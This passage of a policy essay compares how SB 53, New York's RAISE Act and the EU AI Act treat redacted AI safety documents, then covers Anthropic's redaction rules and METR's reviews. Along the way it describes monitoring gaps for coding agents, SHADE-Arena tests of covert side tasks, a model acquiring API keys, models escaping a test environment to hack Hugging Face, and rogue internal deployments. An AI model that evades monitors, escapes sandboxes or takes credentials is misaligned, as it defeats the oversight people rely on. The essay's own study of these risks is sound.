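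Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most categories of incident count only if someone was hurt.

The California Legislature exempted the incident reports, the internal-use summaries and employees' whistleblower reports from the Public Records Act. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify such an exemption, and they found that these reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

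That is a good reason to withhold some passages for some time, but not to withhold every report in full, because the state could black out the dangerous parts and release the rest. The exemption also has no end date, so it still applies after the response to an incident is over. Officials can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when they do.

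From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Anonymising works well when there are hundreds of cases, but SB 53 covers a small number of companies and a narrow set of incidents, so a year's report might describe two events or none. If officials remove enough detail to disguise which company had an accident, readers will learn little more than that one happened.

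Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just big enough to count as large. The penalty applies when a developer fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unnecessary redactions arguably isn't compliant. But the section on penalties provides only for monetary penalties and does not expressly let a judge order the company to publish the missing text.

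### New York's three versions

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act, in March 2025. Like SB 1047, his draft gave the attorney general unredacted access on request and required an independent audit every year. It also allowed redaction on nearly the same grounds, with national security added. The final version was close to SB 53.

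New York lawmakers removed the audit requirement from their AI safety bill before passing it in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported concerns about the cost of audits to developers and their effectiveness. In the same week, experts advising California on AI policy recommended third-party audits.

The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 kept the regulators' access. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for the safety protocol, and the developer could redact only what federal law required. The New York State Assembly allowed developers to redact the public copy to protect trade secrets, the privacy of employees or customers, and information that the law made confidential or otherwise controlled. A developer could also cite public safety, but only "to the extent the developer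 can reasonably predict such risks". That condition would have ruled out the open-ended kind of information hazard that MIRI relied on in 2018.

New York governors often sign a bill in return for amendments that the legislature passes later. Hochul signed the amendments to this bill on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced almost the whole text and moved the starting date to January 2027. The version she signed in December was due to take effect after 90 days, so on a literal reading its stronger rules were in effect for about a week.

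The amended act copies California's grounds for redaction nearly word for word. It makes cybersecurity and national security separate grounds and removes privacy from the list, though a developer can still redact whatever privacy law requires it to protect. It also drops the definition of a trade secret and the requirement that a risk to public safety be predictable.

The amended act removes regulators' right to see the protocol, but it requires developers to describe and justify their redactions to the public, which the December version did not. This seems a poor exchange. A company's explanation for a redaction is useful to a regulator who can compare it with the original, but the amended act gives nobody the right to make that comparison.

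The December version forbade developers to knowingly make false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in their safety documents. The amended act dropped the reference to omissions. The state also no longer has to prove that the developer knew a statement was false, so the act covers careless misstatements, but it excuses misstatements made reasonably and in good faith.

New York also narrowed what developers must report. Under the December version, a critical failure of a technical control counted as a safety incident if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The near miss with the model weights might well have qualified, in which case the company would have had 72 hours to report it. The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline but adopts California's definition, which usually excludes such events.

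The amended act also exempts all incident reports, including those with no commercial value, from New York's freedom of information law. That law already protects trade secrets, as well as other commercial information if disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to a company's competitive position. Without the new exemption, someone requesting an incident report could have made the state show that disclosure would likely cause harm, much as requesters could under the federal test of 1974.

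The amendments to New York's RAISE Act also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this as bringing the penalties closer to those in California's SB 53. The December version of the act had also let the attorney general seek a court order, which could have forced a company to publish a redacted passage.

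New York kept one power that California lacks. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that may consider further reporting and publication requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office could use this power to demand unredacted copies, though a developer would probably challenge such a rule as going further than the legislature intended. The office's annual reports, which start in 2028, may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, subject to the usual exceptions for secrets and security.

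According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has become the third state to enact a frontier AI law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Full text for Brussels, a summary for everyone else

Article 78 of the EU AI Act of 2024 governs how officials, and anyone else who helps to apply the law, must treat the information companies give them, whereas the American laws cover what a company may remove from a public document.

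Authorities must protect intellectual property, trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. They must also protect public and national security, classified information, and the conduct of inspections and legal proceedings. They may request only the data strictly necessary for their work, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The protection for trade secrets does not apply in cases covered by the EU's trade secrets directive, such as when a person reveals wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

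The details for the most capable models are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show its compliance in some other way.

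Under the Code, a company gives the AI Office its safety framework, unredacted, within five business days of confirming it. By the time it releases a model, it also provides a model report on the risks it found and the safeguards it chose. The company may redact this report only if national security law requires it. If the report isn't ready by then, the company can sometimes take another 15 business days, provided it submits an interim version.

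The public gets much less. Signatories publish summarised versions of these documents only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They can remove what they must to keep safeguards effective and protect "sensitive commercial information".

That last phrase is broader than "trade secret", so the Code would let a company withhold from the public a passage that was only commercially sensitive, like the one METR found in Anthropic's report. The AI Office would still receive the passage and could object if the company had used the phrase to hide a danger.

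Members of the public can ask the Commission for documents under a separate 2001 regulation on access to EU records. The regulation protects commercial interests unless there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure". None of the American texts contains a comparable balancing test. Requesters can challenge a refusal in the EU's General Court, but the Commission could reply that Article 78 and its own inspection work require secrecy, so a requester might wait years for an uncertain result.

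### The regimes compared

| Regime | Grounds for keeping text from the public | Who can see the full text | Who may challenge a redaction | Maximum penalty | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Public safety, trade secrets, legal confidentiality | Attorney general on request, yearly auditor | Attorney general | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | None |
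| SB 53 (in force) | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Nobody by express right | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | Predictable risks to public safety, trade secrets, privacy, legal duties | Attorney general and homeland security division on request, except where federal law forbids it | Attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million | None |
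| RAISE Act as amended (from 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Nobody by express right, unless the new office makes a rule | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | AI Office | European Commission; anyone can request the documents and appeal a refusal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the Act or Code; usually 30 years under the access regulation, longer for commercial interests if necessary |

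Suppose a developer wants to withhold two facts in its safety framework about the monitors for its AI coding agent. The monitors read 40% of the agent's sessions, and they skip every session that starts from one internal tool.

It has a good case for redacting the tool's name, which would tell a thief or a misbehaving model exactly where it could act undetected. The case for redacting the 40% figure is weaker, because Anthropic let METR publish a similar number about its own monitoring, and readers need the figure to judge how useful the monitoring is.

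SB 1047 had no separate cybersecurity ground for redaction, so the developer would have had to argue that the redaction protected public safety or a trade secret. The attorney general could have read both facts and sued over the percentage. The auditor would probably have needed both facts too, to check whether the developer was following its own protocol.

Under SB 53, cybersecurity is a good reason to redact the tool's name, but the developer blacks out the whole passage and labels it, for example, "details of internal monitoring, removed to protect cybersecurity". Readers can see that something is missing but can't tell that part of it is a harmless percentage. No official has to read the passage, and the developer may delete its unredacted copy after five years.

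The RAISE Act as signed would have let the developer redact the passage without a label if it could show a predictable risk to public safety, but New York's attorney general could have asked for the text. Under the amended act, the result is the same as in California unless the new office requires developers to submit their full frameworks.

In Europe, the AI Office would receive both facts. The public might get a sentence such as "we monitor our coding agents for misuse", with no sign that a gap or a percentage existed, because the Code doesn't require companies to mark what they remove. The AI Office would know more about the monitoring than any other regulator, but the European public, unlike readers in California, might not know that the company had withheld anything.

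### The case for broad grounds

Lawmakers had sensible reasons to write the grounds for redaction broadly. They cannot list in advance every fact that might help an attacker, and a narrow list quickly goes out of date. SB 1047 shows the danger, because it had no ground that clearly covered the developer's own defences. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and flexible exceptions help make such a mandate workable.

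Secrecy may also encourage companies to report more fully, much as the D.C. Circuit reasoned in 1992 about the nuclear industry's voluntary safety reports. The argument is weaker here because SB 53 makes reporting compulsory, but a company can comply while disclosing very little. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

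Each regulator that holds a full description of how a company protects its model weights also gives foreign spies another target, and state agencies do not have a reputation for strong computer security. If twenty states each demanded the unredacted framework, companies could reasonably cite security as a ground for withholding parts of it even from regulators.

The argument about candour applies mainly to incident reports, since companies write frameworks and transparency reports for publication anyway. The worry about copies is a reason to have one well-protected reader, as in the EU, or to let officials inspect the text on the company's premises, but not a reason to have no reader at all.

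Broad grounds for redaction are therefore much less troubling when a competent official sees the full text, because a vague term such as "cybersecurity" then limits only what the public can read, and the official can object if the company stretches it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act allow redaction on broad grounds but don't give an official the full text. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told a conference in February 2026 that audits might return under California's next governor, Broadband Breakfast reported.

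### xAI's trade-secret claim

A legislature that leaves out an exception for trade secrets risks a constitutional challenge. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, has no such exception. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court three days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public.

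IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The trade secret argument rests on the Fifth, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it.

Earlier cases give xAI some support. In 1984, in a dispute between the pesticide maker Monsanto and the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property of this kind, but that a company has no claim over data it submitted knowing that the agency might publish them. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report each brand's ingredients for possible publication, and a list of ingredients is quite similar to a list of datasets.

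AB 2013, though, requires only a general description of the data, which is less than a recipe. In a commentary, LawAI, a research group on law and AI, also doubted xAI's theory that the law amounts to an automatic taking, in which the government seizes property outright or destroys its whole value. LawAI knew of no case in which anyone had won on that theory over a trade secret.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reported that he found xAI's property claim too abstract. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* explains that Bernal agreed training data could in theory be a trade secret,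 but xAI had not shown that its own datasets or methods were unusually sensitive compared with its competitors'. He also thought the summaries could help people decide whether to trust a model.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of California. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a digital policy group, expected a decision later in the year and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. Bernal's refusal appears to be the latest ruling.

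The decision is preliminary, and xAI could still produce better evidence. Even so, it shows that the burden of proof matters a great deal. Bernal asked what was special about xAI's data, much as the European Medicines Agency asks drug companies to explain each redaction, and did not accept a general statement about valuable datasets. Under SB 53, a developer can make the same general statement beside a redaction and has to prove it only if the attorney general takes the developer to court.

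If xAI wins, however, lawmakers elsewhere will have a strong reason to copy SB 53's exception, because it is hard to argue that a law takes companies' trade secrets when it lets companies redact them.

### Enforcement so far

California's main enforcement action against a frontier developer concerns the developer's conduct, not its redactions. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after the company's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Around October 1, his office served a subpoena with further questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Investigators can use such a subpoena to obtain documents that SB 53 gives nobody a right to read, but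 only once they have something to investigate.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, both under general state law. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either remedy could cost the company far more than SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation.

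The complaint also concerns secrecy. Bonta wrote that nobody knows the true extent of OpenAI's violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

No company is publicly known to have been penalized under SB 53 for an unjustified redaction. After less than a year, the lack of known penalties is little evidence of how well companies have complied, particularly since officials don't routinely see what companies removed. New York cannot enforce its amended act until January 2027, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

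### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal law overrides these state rules. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but an order cannot repeal a state statute. To put pressure on states instead, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge their laws in court, and the Commerce Department was told to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The task force joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026).

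In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act on a blueprint under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The blueprint would still let states enforce general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers. Such a rule would threaten SB 53 much more than it would threaten Bonta's lawsuit.

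The three-year freeze on state laws in the June 2026 House draft would have displaced AB 2013. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that, in exchange, large developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. This requirement would have provided stronger access to unredacted information than anything California or New York has enacted. Penalties would have reached $1 million per violation per day. The audits would have expired along with the freeze after three years unless Congress renewed them.

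SB 53 already defers to federal rules in two places. One provision lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting system as a substitute for the state's own, even if the state receives no copies of the reports. New York's amended act allows the same substitution but requires that the state receive copies.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal agency tested a model under a contract that required the results to stay secret, the developer could leave those results out of its California transparency report, and the duty to explain a redaction might not apply either. New York's amended act has no equivalent exception.

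## Company redaction rules and the first outside reviews, 2025 to 2026

California and New York laws do not expressly give any official the right to read what a developer redacts, so routine checks on redactions in the United States depend on what companies volunteer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out unusually detailed redaction rules in sections 3.5 and 3.6. The evaluator METR has tested these rules, first on Anthropic's reports and then, in early 2026, in an assessment of four companies.

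### What Anthropic may redact

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Under section 3.5, Anthropic publishes a version of each risk report and aims to keep redactions to a minimum. The section lists four grounds for redaction (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy), but only as examples, so Anthropic could redact a passage for other reasons without breaking the policy.

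Some of the named grounds for redaction are broader than their headings suggest. "Intellectual property protection" covers trade secrets and training methods, but also "other confidential business information", which may not be intellectual property. Legal compliance includes contracts with third parties, so signing a contract can give Anthropic a legal reason to withhold information. The public safety ground applies to information that someone could exploit to cause harm, however unlikely that is.

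Anthropic's list of grounds for redaction does not include security. To redact a gap in its own defences, the company has to cite public safety or a ground that is not on the list. California's law, by contrast, lists cybersecurity separately.

Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, but it only "aims" to give a brief justification. It warns that many of these justifications will be very general, so they may not tell readers much.

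The July version also allows redactions inside the company. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get the full report. Now at least 200 employees do, and the other regular-clearance staff get a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some information was important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it means fewer people can notice when the public version leaves out too much, a job the policy expressly gives to employees.

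### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic has to obtain a full external review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

A report is significantly redacted if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, to the point that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with Anthropic. The safety officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that judgement. The Trust's trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board. The wording suggests that any one of the four can decide alone, so the Trust could judge a report significantly redacted even if management disagreed.

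This definition is hard to meet. A report doesn't qualify if its redactions hide something important but still let readers assess the overall conclusion. The definition also covers only redactions, so facts that Anthropic leaves out of both versions don't count.

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the previous rate, find it plausible that automated research caused much of the increase, and think the trend likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

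Researchers who work twice as fast would not necessarily double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times as large. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which makes it 9 × 9 = 81 times as large. Anthropic compares progress with both the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research and the rate it would otherwise expect.

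If the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools but stays steady with them, the tools have doubled it. Anthropic decided in July that this case does not cross the threshold, reasoning that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement and that steady progress is not a sign of that. Excluding this case makes sense if the threshold is a warning of danger, but less sense if it triggers outside review, because outsiders have a strong reason to check a company whose research depends that heavily on its own models.

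Anthropic apparently did not think it had crossed the threshold by August 2026. The Next Web reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production systems, and that Anthropic thought this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its most concrete tests no longer capture increases in its models' capabilities. Whether a review is compulsory therefore depends on the company's own estimate of something it finds increasingly hard to measure.

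Since both conditions must hold, no review is needed for a heavily redacted report on a weaker model or for an unredacted report on a model that could replace the whole research staff. The unredacted report is presumably exempt because outsiders could assess the evidence themselves.

The Trust can bypass both conditions. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), an April update let the Trust request an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust on that choice. However, a review that the Trust requests may be private.

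In a full review, outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, redacted only where the law requires it or where Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Different reviewers can take different sections, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. They must not disclose confidential details such as a model's size, cost or architecture, but are otherwise free to publish criticism of the report or the company.

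The policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Under the policy, reviewers also should not be teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on" AI companies continuing to work with them. Without the word "entirely," the rule could exclude any evaluator that needs private access, because all such evaluators depend on the companies to some extent.

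### Did the grounds widen?

In 2024 Anthropic promised to publish key information about its tests and deployments, "not including sensitive details". The promise did not specify grounds for withholding details or limit what could be withheld. For a pilot risk report in October 2025, the company cited misuse and commercial sensitivity as its two reasons for redactions. Anthropic listed the current four grounds in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, and has not changed their wording since.

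The list's growth from two reasons to four is poor evidence that Anthropic now withholds more. The two reasons explained the redactions in a single report, whereas the four are a general rule, and "sensitive details" could have covered all four. The five redactions that METR examined in March 2026 still fell under just two headings. A clearer sign that the rules loosened is that Anthropic dropped the word "directly" from its description of text that would increase the risk of misuse, as mentioned in the first section.

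The rules around the grounds for redaction changed more, some becoming stricter and others looser. Version 3.0 did not require Anthropic to disclose each redaction. Version 3.4 does, although Anthropic says its previous report already met that standard. The Trust gained powers in April, and most employees lost their right to the full text in July. Anthropic also rewrote the research threshold twice. The February threshold was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The later versions are more precise, but the July decision about steady progress resolved an ambiguity in a way that makes fewer reviews compulsory.

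### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, said much less about redaction in its April 2025 version. OpenAI promised to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying a major model, but said it might redact or summarise these where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. These reasons were also only examples, and OpenAI did not promise to mark each redaction. It planned to use outside evaluators, where feasible, when it judged that a deployment warranted deeper testing. Their job was to test models and safeguards, not to judge what OpenAI had withheld.

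Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 was mainly about informing governments. If a model reached one of the framework's critical capability levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aimed to share information with the appropriate authorities, subject to concerns about proprietary and sensitive material. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 described continuing to share information through model cards and research papers. Neither document had a redaction rule comparable to Anthropic's.

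California's law now requires all of these companies to describe the redactions in their safety frameworks and transparency reports, so they differ less in how they mark redactions than they did in 2025. The bigger difference is that Anthropic's policy provides for an outsider to read the withheld text and publish an opinion on whether withholding it was reasonable. Most of the criticism below concerns Anthropic, largely because it was the company that allowed an outside review.

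### Four criteria for judging a redaction

Section 3.6 asks reviewers to judge Anthropic's redactions on four criteria:

- Scope: how much the company removed, and what kind of material it was.
- Justification: whether the reviewer agrees with the reason given to the public.
- Balance: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
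- Materiality: whether any redaction bears on the reviewer's disagreements with the report's claims.

A redaction can have a valid justification and still fail the balancing test. A company might truthfully label a passage a trade secret even though the public's need for it is much greater than the commercial loss from publishing it. The balancing test adds this comparison, which the legal definition of a trade secret lacks.

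The materiality criterion is oddly narrow because it covers only redactions that matter to a reviewer's disagreements. Read literally, it does not count a redaction as material if the redacted evidence persuades the reviewer that the company is right, although a member of the public would need the same evidence to be persuaded.

### The pilot report of October 2025

In 2025, before these criteria were part of the policy, Anthropic asked METR to apply them to a pilot report on sabotage. The report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, which Anthropic considered very low but not negligible. Anthropic also gave the redacted text to an internal team that stress-tests its safety arguments and to technical employees more broadly (Anthropic, 2025).

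METR's staff received both versions in August and agreed in October that the risk was low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the redactions were relatively small. They concerned how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which assures readers that the redactions do not affect the rest of the text.

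METR accepted both of Anthropic's reasons and agreed that the missing details would plausibly help competitors. It thought publishing them would have done little for transparency or safety, or even made things worse.

Two of the redacted items still mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" used to train Opus 4. Effective compute is the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The estimate helped METR judge whether Opus 4 could be dramatically more capable than the earlier Sonnet 3.7. The other described how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which METR needed to know before agreeing that the report's conclusions applied to both.

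METR thought it was right to redact these items but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. In the final public version, readers learned that Anthropic had shared an estimate and some details with METR, but they did not get the number. They had to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic to some extent because it could not directly verify the estimate. This was still better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR could ask how the company had arrived at the estimate and received part of the method.

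METR also interpreted materiality more broadly than the literal wording, since the withheld information supported its agreement with Anthropic. This broader reading seems right, because withheld evidence deserves at least as much attention when it makes a company look safe as when it makes the company look dangerous.

The most valuable part of the review was a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. One assumption was that training had not directly rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. Anthropic first indicated that this pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only compared the full and redacted versions would have missed this, because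 Anthropic had not known it either.

METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. To check them, it got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It had completed only one interview by publication, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One volunteer cannot confirm much about a large company, but the method is good because a company would find it harder to mislead a reviewer if staff answered the same questions independently.

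### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic completed a similar sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the version it received on February 11 and a revised version from March 3, and published both reviews together (METR, 2026). Anthropic withheld five passages of the full report from the public and marked each with a footnote.

| Redacted passages | Anthropic's label | METR's view of the label |
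|---|---|---|
| Three | Intellectual property protection | Accurate |
| One | Intellectual property protection | Acceptable, because the passage is commercially sensitive, though it contains no intellectual property |
| One | Public safety reasons | "Public safety and operational security reasons" would be more appropriate |

The public safety passage is the only one whose label METR would have changed. A reader who sees "public safety" may assume that the redacted text would help people build a weapon, when the redaction also protects the company's own operations. Anthropic's policy doesn't list security as a ground for redaction, so it gives staff no obvious reason to use that more accurate label.

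METR was more forgiving about the passage that contained no intellectual property, and Anthropic's policy now supports that view because it groups confidential business information with intellectual property. But most readers will associate "intellectual property" with a training method. A passage that is only commercially sensitive could be about a price or a customer, and the public interest in those is quite different.

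On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The exception was some information in one passage, which METR thought Anthropic could release with little downside.

Anthropic's private correspondence with METR probably influenced METR's conclusions more than the redacted text, which had little effect. METR had planned to criticise the company for not explaining why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the criticism. Readers know that METR found the explanation adequate, but not what it was.

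Some of the information Anthropic shared privately with METR was awkward for the company. Anthropic said that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during normal work without attracting attention. The weaker performance made the model slightly less worrying, but the methodological problems made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in other experiments. Anthropic also gave METR more details about the model's tendency to acquire API keys, which are credentials for using software services, and said the tendency had no clear source.

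The public knows these facts only because METR included them in its review and Anthropic allowed it to. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included these facts in its own report. The four criteria apply to redactions, so they don't cover information that a company leaves out of the document and sends to the reviewer in a message.

### A section with nothing blacked out

The limits of the criteria became more obvious in METR's next review. Later in February 2026, Anthropic published its first full risk report under the new policy. METR assessed the section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

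According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. The request evidently did not cover the appendix Anthropic had redacted elsewhere in the risk report. Yet the automated R&D section relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and the survey of 16 staff described earlier. METR again did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

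METR learned through the private correspondence of an error in Anthropic's report that no outside reader could have found. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants thought Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold. It told METR that one of the five people it had followed up with never directly answered that question, because they had clearly been answering a different one. METR considered this a significant issue, since Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and expected the company to correct it.

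METR also received the survey questions. The lowest probability option was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. Participants who thought the chance was 1% and those who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer, so even 16 clear answers could not establish that the risk was very low. The survey's title and introduction also told participants that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out. METR worried that this might encourage answers that made the model look less capable.

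METR judged the evidence in the section inadequate to support Anthropic's conclusion, a serious criticism that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research during months of public use.

Anthropic could veto both of METR's 2026 reviews described here for any reason, and could also redact confidential information from them. The policy gives reviewers more freedom in a full external review, where they can publish anything that is not confidential. METR said Anthropic had the veto because the process was still a pilot, and it wants companies to be limited to redactions in future reviews. Anthropic never used the veto, but a reviewer who knows about one may write more cautiously, and outsiders can't detect this from the published text.

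### Four companies in one assessment

METR obtained better terms for its next project, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it.

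Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also gave METR nonpublic information about the models' abilities, the company's internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its nonpublic facts METR could disclose, and METR used the approved facts to write the public report.

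The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft as a courtesy one week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was a clear improvement on the reviews that Anthropic could have vetoed.

The companies' lack of a veto over publication mattered less than it may seem, because any company could leave the project silently until it approved the use of its nonpublic information. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, along with its information, without the public ever knowing that it had taken part. Once a company had given its approval, it could no longer control what METR concluded from the information, and most of the project's added independence came from this.

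The silent exit also makes it hard to generalise from the findings. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole. This may not have happened, since all four well-known participants stayed, but outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any of their nonpublic information. METR mentioned these changes only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that judgement subjective. It said nothing else the companies withheld was important to its conclusions, but acknowledged that several interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without any notice in the text.

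This rule for marking redactions is weaker than the one Anthropic now applies to its own reports, which requires each redaction to be visible. METR asked readers to rely on its judgement of what was material. A specialist with other concerns, such as one company's security, might have found some of the missing details very important.

METR said that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It also said that it had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

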